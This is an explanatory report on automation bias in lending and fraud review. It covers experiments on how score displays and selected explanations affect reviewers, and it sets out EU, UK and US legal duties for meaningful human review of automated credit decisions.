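The designs that reduced over-reliance most also got the worst ratings from users. These designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so an employer might see the least improvement among the staff who need it most. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs also reduced reliance on correct advice.

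A 30-second delay per case adds almost nothing to a loan officer's half-hour meeting, but it adds more than eight hours to the review of 1,000 card payments. Some of that time would be useful if the analysts spent it studying the payments.

Later tests suggest that deciding first is not enough. All of He and colleagues' participants made their own decision before seeing the model's, yet those shown explanations still gave up most of their correct answers when its advice was wrong. The chat about people's own reasons, also meant to make them think harder, did no better than the ordinary chat. Choosing first did not significantly protect the headphone buyers from a bad recommendation either.

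### Showing less of the score

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested whether loan specialists make better decisions when they see less of a model's score. The 149 participants had worked in lending for an average of 12 years. Each reviewed 50 real applications from the lender Home Credit, in five sets of ten, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. The decisions were hypothetical, but the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid on time.

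The specialists saw a different display with each set: the application alone, the application with the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, or the application with a message showing only whether that estimate was above 30%, 50% or 70%.

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and full score | 70% |
| Application and whether the score was above 30% | 69% |
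| Application and whether the score was above 50% | 74% |
| Application and whether the score was above 70% | 67% |

Approving every applicant would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the model would have been right 82%. Specialists were not significantly more accurate with the full score than with no model. With the 50% message, they were 4 percentage points more accurate than with the full score and 6 points more accurate than when working alone. They were also about three seconds faster per application with this message than with the full score.

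### Why hiding detail helped

The specialists gave their own impressions too much weight. Suppose a specialist thinks an applicant has a 35% chance of repaying, while the model estimates 55%. If the specialist gives their own view 60% of the weight, they end up at 43% and reject the loan:

0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 55% = 43%

Now suppose they learn only that the score is above 50%, and that scores in this range average 80%. They end up at 53% and approve the loan:

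0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 80% = 53%

The message gives a weak recommendation more weight by grouping it with strong ones. It does no harm to an applicant with a score of 95%, because the specialist would approve them either way. A poorly chosen cut-off loses this advantage, because a specialist told that a score is above 30% learns little about whether the applicant is more likely than not to repay.

The specialists had no useful information that the model lacked. The model's input included everything in the application, and adding the specialists' own estimates to its score did not improve predictions of repayment. The message improved the specialists' decisions by bringing those decisions closer to the model's recommendations. A specialist who accepted every recommendation would have had an over-reliance rate of 100% and the best accuracy available.

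The specialists in this experiment trusted the score too little, so the results show how to reduce under-reliance. Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory predicts that a yes-or-no message can also help people who trust a score too much.

Hiding the score could do harm where officers have soft information. An officer who learns that a business has just lost its biggest customer might sensibly overrule a score of 55% but not one of 95%, and couldn't tell the two apart if shown only a "yes". Dreyfuss and Hoong are running further experiments in which people have information that the model lacks.

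The right cut-off also depends on what mistakes cost. It was 50% here because the experiment penalised wrong approvals and wrong rejections equally. For the lender described earlier, which loses $6,000 on a default and earns $500 on a repaid loan, it would be about 92% (6,000 / 6,500). If this lender used the 50% cut-off, the message would recommend approving applicants with a 51% chance of repaying, and the lender would lose an average of $2,685 on each of those loans.

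The benefit varied between specialists. Men and women were about equally accurate without the model, but the 50% message raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by only 2.6. Less experienced specialists also gained more. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate from past decisions that choosing a cut-off for each person would add another 2.5 points, but they have not yet tested this. Many specialists would not have chosen the display that worked best. When offered a choice, 69 wanted the full score, 45 wanted a yes-or-no message and 35 wanted no AI.

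Simpler advice does not always help. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found no benefit from it in a fact-checking experiment. *Check the box!* (2023), the hiring experiment in which a warning about errors increased checking, recommends giving people data that is less summarised. Its participants spent less time on a part of the screen when it showed highly summarised data. Dreyfuss and Hoong count saved time as a benefit, which makes sense when reviewers have nothing to add. When reviewers might find something the model has missed, spending less time could mean they are not checking carefully enough.

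### Choosing which reasons to show

Software can also choose which evidence a person sees. In experiments on predicting incomes and reoffending, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 comment on how each fact about a person might have led to the model's recommendation. The comments made no significant difference, whether people saw them all at once or one at a time in random order.

The researchers then built a system to select the comments. It predicts what the person would have decided alone and combines this with the model's recommendation to estimate the right answer. It then shows the comments most likely to move the person towards that answer, and stops when no remaining comment seems likely to help.

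In an experiment with 844 people, those who saw selected comments followed fewer wrong recommendations than every other group that had the model's help, and were more accurate than most of these groups. They did not reject significantly more right recommendations. They saw about three comments per income prediction, compared with about five when the comments came in random order. When everyone saw a similar number, the selected comments still worked better, so the improvement did not come just from showing fewer.

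The system worked by presenting one side of the case. On the income task, 64% of the comments it chose supported the model when its best guess matched the model's, but only 11% did when the two differed. If the system's guess is accurate enough to justify steering people towards it, a lender might do better to use it as the recommendation and show analysts the evidence on both sides.

Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to manipulate decisions. Even when nobody intends harm, it can select reasons that a lender would not want its staff to use. The comments it selected most often on the income task included claims that being male might raise a person's chance of a high income and that being divorced might lower it.

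### Second reviewers and planted errors

Adding a second reviewer may not help if both reviewers trust the same system. *Check the box!* describes a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. A lender that wants a second opinion would probably do better to hide the model's recommendation and the first reviewer's decision from the second reviewer.

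Training can let people experience the system's mistakes. *Check the box!* also cites experiments in which people learning to control an industrial process practised with a support system that sometimes failed, and relied on it less afterwards. Relying on a system less improves decisions only if people become better at rejecting bad advice in particular, instead of turning against a good model as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did.

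General warnings are easier to give but work less reliably, as was seen when shoppers read an article about false information. Paying employees in a way that makes them bear some of the cost of their mistakes can encourage checking, but it can also change which mistakes they make, as the new evaluation policy at the Zhejiang lender may have done.

### Testing for both errors

A remedy can reduce over-reliance a lot without improving decisions. The reviewer in the earlier example accepted 14 of 20 wrong recommendations and rejected 4 of 80 right ones, making 18 errors. If a new screen made the reviewer more sceptical, so that they accepted only 10 of the wrong ones but rejected 8 of the right ones, they would still make 18 errors.

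| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 70% | 50% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 10% |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |

At the earlier lender's costs, the new screen would raise profit by $22,000 if the four errors it prevents are wrong approvals and the four it causes are wrong rejections. In the opposite case, it would lower profit by $22,000. A lender that measured only over-reliance would call the screen a success either way.

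A lender could test a screen by planting old loans with known outcomes among an analyst's real cases. Some would carry a correct recommendation and others a deliberately wrong one, with approvals and rejections in both groups. The lender could plant only a few, so that the errors did not make analysts distrust the real recommendations. Because outcomes exist only for loans that the lender made, the test would also be less informative about the kind of applicant the lender usually refuses.

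The test has to be large enough to detect both changes. The lender would need about 93 wrong recommendations per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in over-reliance from 70% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 435 correct recommendations per screen to have the same chance of detecting the rise in under-reliance from 5% to 10%. A test with 100 of each per screen would probably detect the benefit but not the harm.

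## Legal duties to review automated decisions

Lawmakers in the EU and the UK have tried to prevent token human review by asking whether the reviewer has real influence over the decision. Without this test, a bank could comply by paying someone to confirm every rejection its model recommends. US lenders have no general duty to have a person review credit decisions, but they must give applicants the reasons for a refusal.

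### When a reviewer counts

The main EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the person invokes it.

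A company may still automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it, for example to monitor fraud. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision is "solely" automated unless a reviewer has the authority and competence to change it and considers all the relevant data. Front-desk staff at German banks would therefore not count as reviewers when the result is a clear red, but the risk analysts who review yellow cases could. Even an analyst with full authority may defer to the score, and HIIG found that some bank employees did not know what kind of system they were using or what its limits were.

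The rule also gives lenders a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. If a lender can convince a regulator that its reviewers are meaningfully involved, it avoids both the prohibition and the safeguards that come with it. An applicant whose case was reviewed carelessly could then have fewer rights than one whose case was decided entirely by a computer.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

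The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where a consumer's score was too low. The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the credit agency that produced the score, would not have had to explain it, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally would not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

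A bank therefore can't take a score outside the rules on automated decisions just by having staff handle the application after the score arrives. But the ruling did not ban credit scoring. SCHUFA could still rely on one of the exceptions, and the CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

The judges did not set a percentage for "strongly", and a high refusal rate can have more than one cause. If a bank refuses 196 of 200 applicants with low scores, its staff may have deferred to the score, or they may have checked every file and found good reasons for each refusal. A regulator would have to look at how the staff reached their decisions to know which happened.

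### Explaining a score

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. But the information the agency gave her, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good. The court handling the case therefore asked whether people must be able to check what such agencies tell them.

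The CJEU ruled in 2025 that people whose credit is assessed automatically have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and why it produced the result. A company can't meet this duty by handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that companies could tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is the counterfactual explanation that Cau and Spano tested on loan decisions. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

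An explanation lets someone who was refused credit, and so has the most to gain from a correction, check the decision, often using facts that were missing from the model's data and unknown to the reviewer. Explanations do little to catch wrong approvals, because someone who has received a loan they can't afford has no obvious reason to challenge the decision.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, closes part of the gap in Article 22. If a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing at all, the consumer can ask for an explanation, give their views and have the lender review the decision. The lender can't avoid these duties by involving an employee earlier in the process.

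Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise between governments appeared to drop this change. Member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of reports from the German news site Netzpolitik. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing Article 22 remained in force.

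### The AI Act and automation bias

Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, providers of "high-risk" systems must enable the people who oversee them to understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. Providers must also enable these people to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system, which the Act calls automation bias. A separate article requires companies that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

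The Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. A bank would therefore owe these duties for a model that recommends refusing a loan, but not for one that flags a payment as suspicious. This is odd because losing access to the money in a frozen account may hurt a customer more than being refused a loan. Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to a freeze if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

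The exemption does not extend to public benefits. The Act separately lists systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, so a model like the Dutch one would probably count as high-risk.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes credit scoring, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Even after that date, the duties will cover a private lender's existing system only if its design changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 could avoid them until it makes such a change. Public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030.

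The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Some lending systems may never be covered by the Act, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. HIIG found that most German lending systems still work this way. The system that wrongly accused claimants in Michigan did too. The GDPR does not distinguish between this kind of software and AI.

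### Does awareness help?

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct a discriminatory model. The participants chose between pairs of job or loan applicants. The bankers' pay depended on how much money a chosen applicant had returned in an earlier lending game.

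Some participants had no model, some used a fair model that ignored gender and nationality, and others used a discriminatory model that took both into account and strongly favoured men. The researchers told users of the discriminatory model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They were still as likely to follow its advice as users of the fair model were to follow theirs, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

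The freedom to override also caused problems. Some users of the fair model overrode it to suit their own preferences. The model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override.

The study tests Article 14 only indirectly, because its warning was about discrimination rather than automation bias. Participants also had a financial reason to follow a model they thought would predict well. But the result is a bad sign for a law that relies on awareness, because these professionals knew what was wrong with the model and followed it anyway.

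Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibilities in a way that does not match the causes of automation bias. For example, a software provider can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides how long an analyst has to read a file.

### British and American rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". When judging this, a company must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling the person.

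UK companies can automate significant decisions more freely than before, although stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Lenders can generally automate decisions on ordinary loan applications, so the test of meaningful human involvement mostly determines whether the applicant gets these safeguards.

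US law concentrates on the reasons lenders give for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The applicant is entitled to the specific reasons, and "your score was too low" is not specific enough. If a low score caused the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passed the scoring stage but a loan officer then refused them, the reasons must come from what the officer considered.

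A specific reason for a rejection can expose faulty data. For example, an applicant who is told that they are using too much of their available credit may discover that another lender never reported their credit limit. But a lender can accurately report why its model rejected someone even when the model was wrong, and Regulation B does not require anyone to check the model's recommendation before the lender acts on it.

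US bank regulators address reliance on models across an institution more directly. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), recommends "effective challenge", which is critical examination of a model by objective experts who have enough independence and influence to get it changed. It also recommends comparing a model's output with actual outcomes, which could reveal that a score no longer predicts defaults. The experts challenge the model as a whole, so their work does not ensure that an analyst questions its recommendation in a particular file.

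The guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover systems based on fixed rules, generative AI or AI agents. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the kinds that the guidance does not cover. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew that agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

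### Green's objection

Rules that require human review rely on reviewers to recognise wrong recommendations. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because a government agency can defend its use of a flawed model by pointing to the person who checks it. When the model fails, the agency and the software company can shift the blame to that person.

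Green would require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and to provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it.

The evidence from lending and fraud supports much of Green's objection, but not all of it. The objection is most convincing when reviewers have the same data as the model and a minute to look at it. It is less convincing when they have information of their own, since suppliers in Costello and colleagues' experiment reduced late payments when they could adjust the model's recommendations. This suggests asking each lender for evidence about its own reviewers instead of assuming that human review works or fails.

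One reply to Green is that review also gives people someone to appeal to. A reviewer who could not have spotted a mistake in the original file may correct it easily once the applicant sends a missing payslip. An appeal can therefore succeed even if reviewers are poor at finding errors on their own.

Appeals directly help only the people who make them. Suppose a lender wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants, 7% of them appeal (roughly the share of Michigan's fraud cases that appeals resolved), and 80% of the appeals succeed. The lender corrects 56 mistakes and leaves 944. Those 56 cases can still help other applicants if the lender investigates them. If 40 of the appeals succeeded because the model had misread the applicants' parental leave, the lender could correct the model and reopen other rejections with the same problem.

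An employer that penalises reviewers for overriding a model, or gives them no time to do so, should not be able to hold them responsible for agreeing with it. Investigators would need records of what the reviewer could see, how long they had and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with the model.

### Evidence a regulator could demand

According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), "effective" oversight is still difficult to define and will be complex to test for. A regulator could begin by checking how often reviewers override the model, in which direction, and how the overridden cases turn out.

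Suppose the models at two banks each recommend rejecting 1,000 applicants, and reviewers approve 50 of them. The table uses the earlier lender's figures of a $6,000 loss on a default and a $500 gain on a repaid loan.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections that reviewers overturned | 50 | 50 |
| Borrowers who then defaulted | 2 | 10 |
| Profit or loss from these overrides | $12,000 profit | $40,000 loss |

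Both banks have an override rate of 5%, but only Bank A's overrides made money. A legal minimum for override rates would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by overturning recommendations at random.

Neither bank's figures show how many of the other 950 applicants would have repaid. To check for over-reliance in those cases, a regulator could have other analysts reassess a random sample of the files without seeing the score or the original decision. If these analysts would have approved many of the applicants, the original reviewers may have deferred too much to the score. This would not prove that the applicants would have repaid, but the regulator could use it to choose which files to examine more closely.

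Timing records are cheaper to collect than the results of tests with planted errors. A reviewer who confirms 300 rejections in an hour has spent an average of 12 seconds on each, which is unlikely to be enough to consider all the relevant data. Longer times don't prove that the reviewer considered the data, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. A regulator could therefore also ask for the test results, including how often reviewers rejected correct recommendations.
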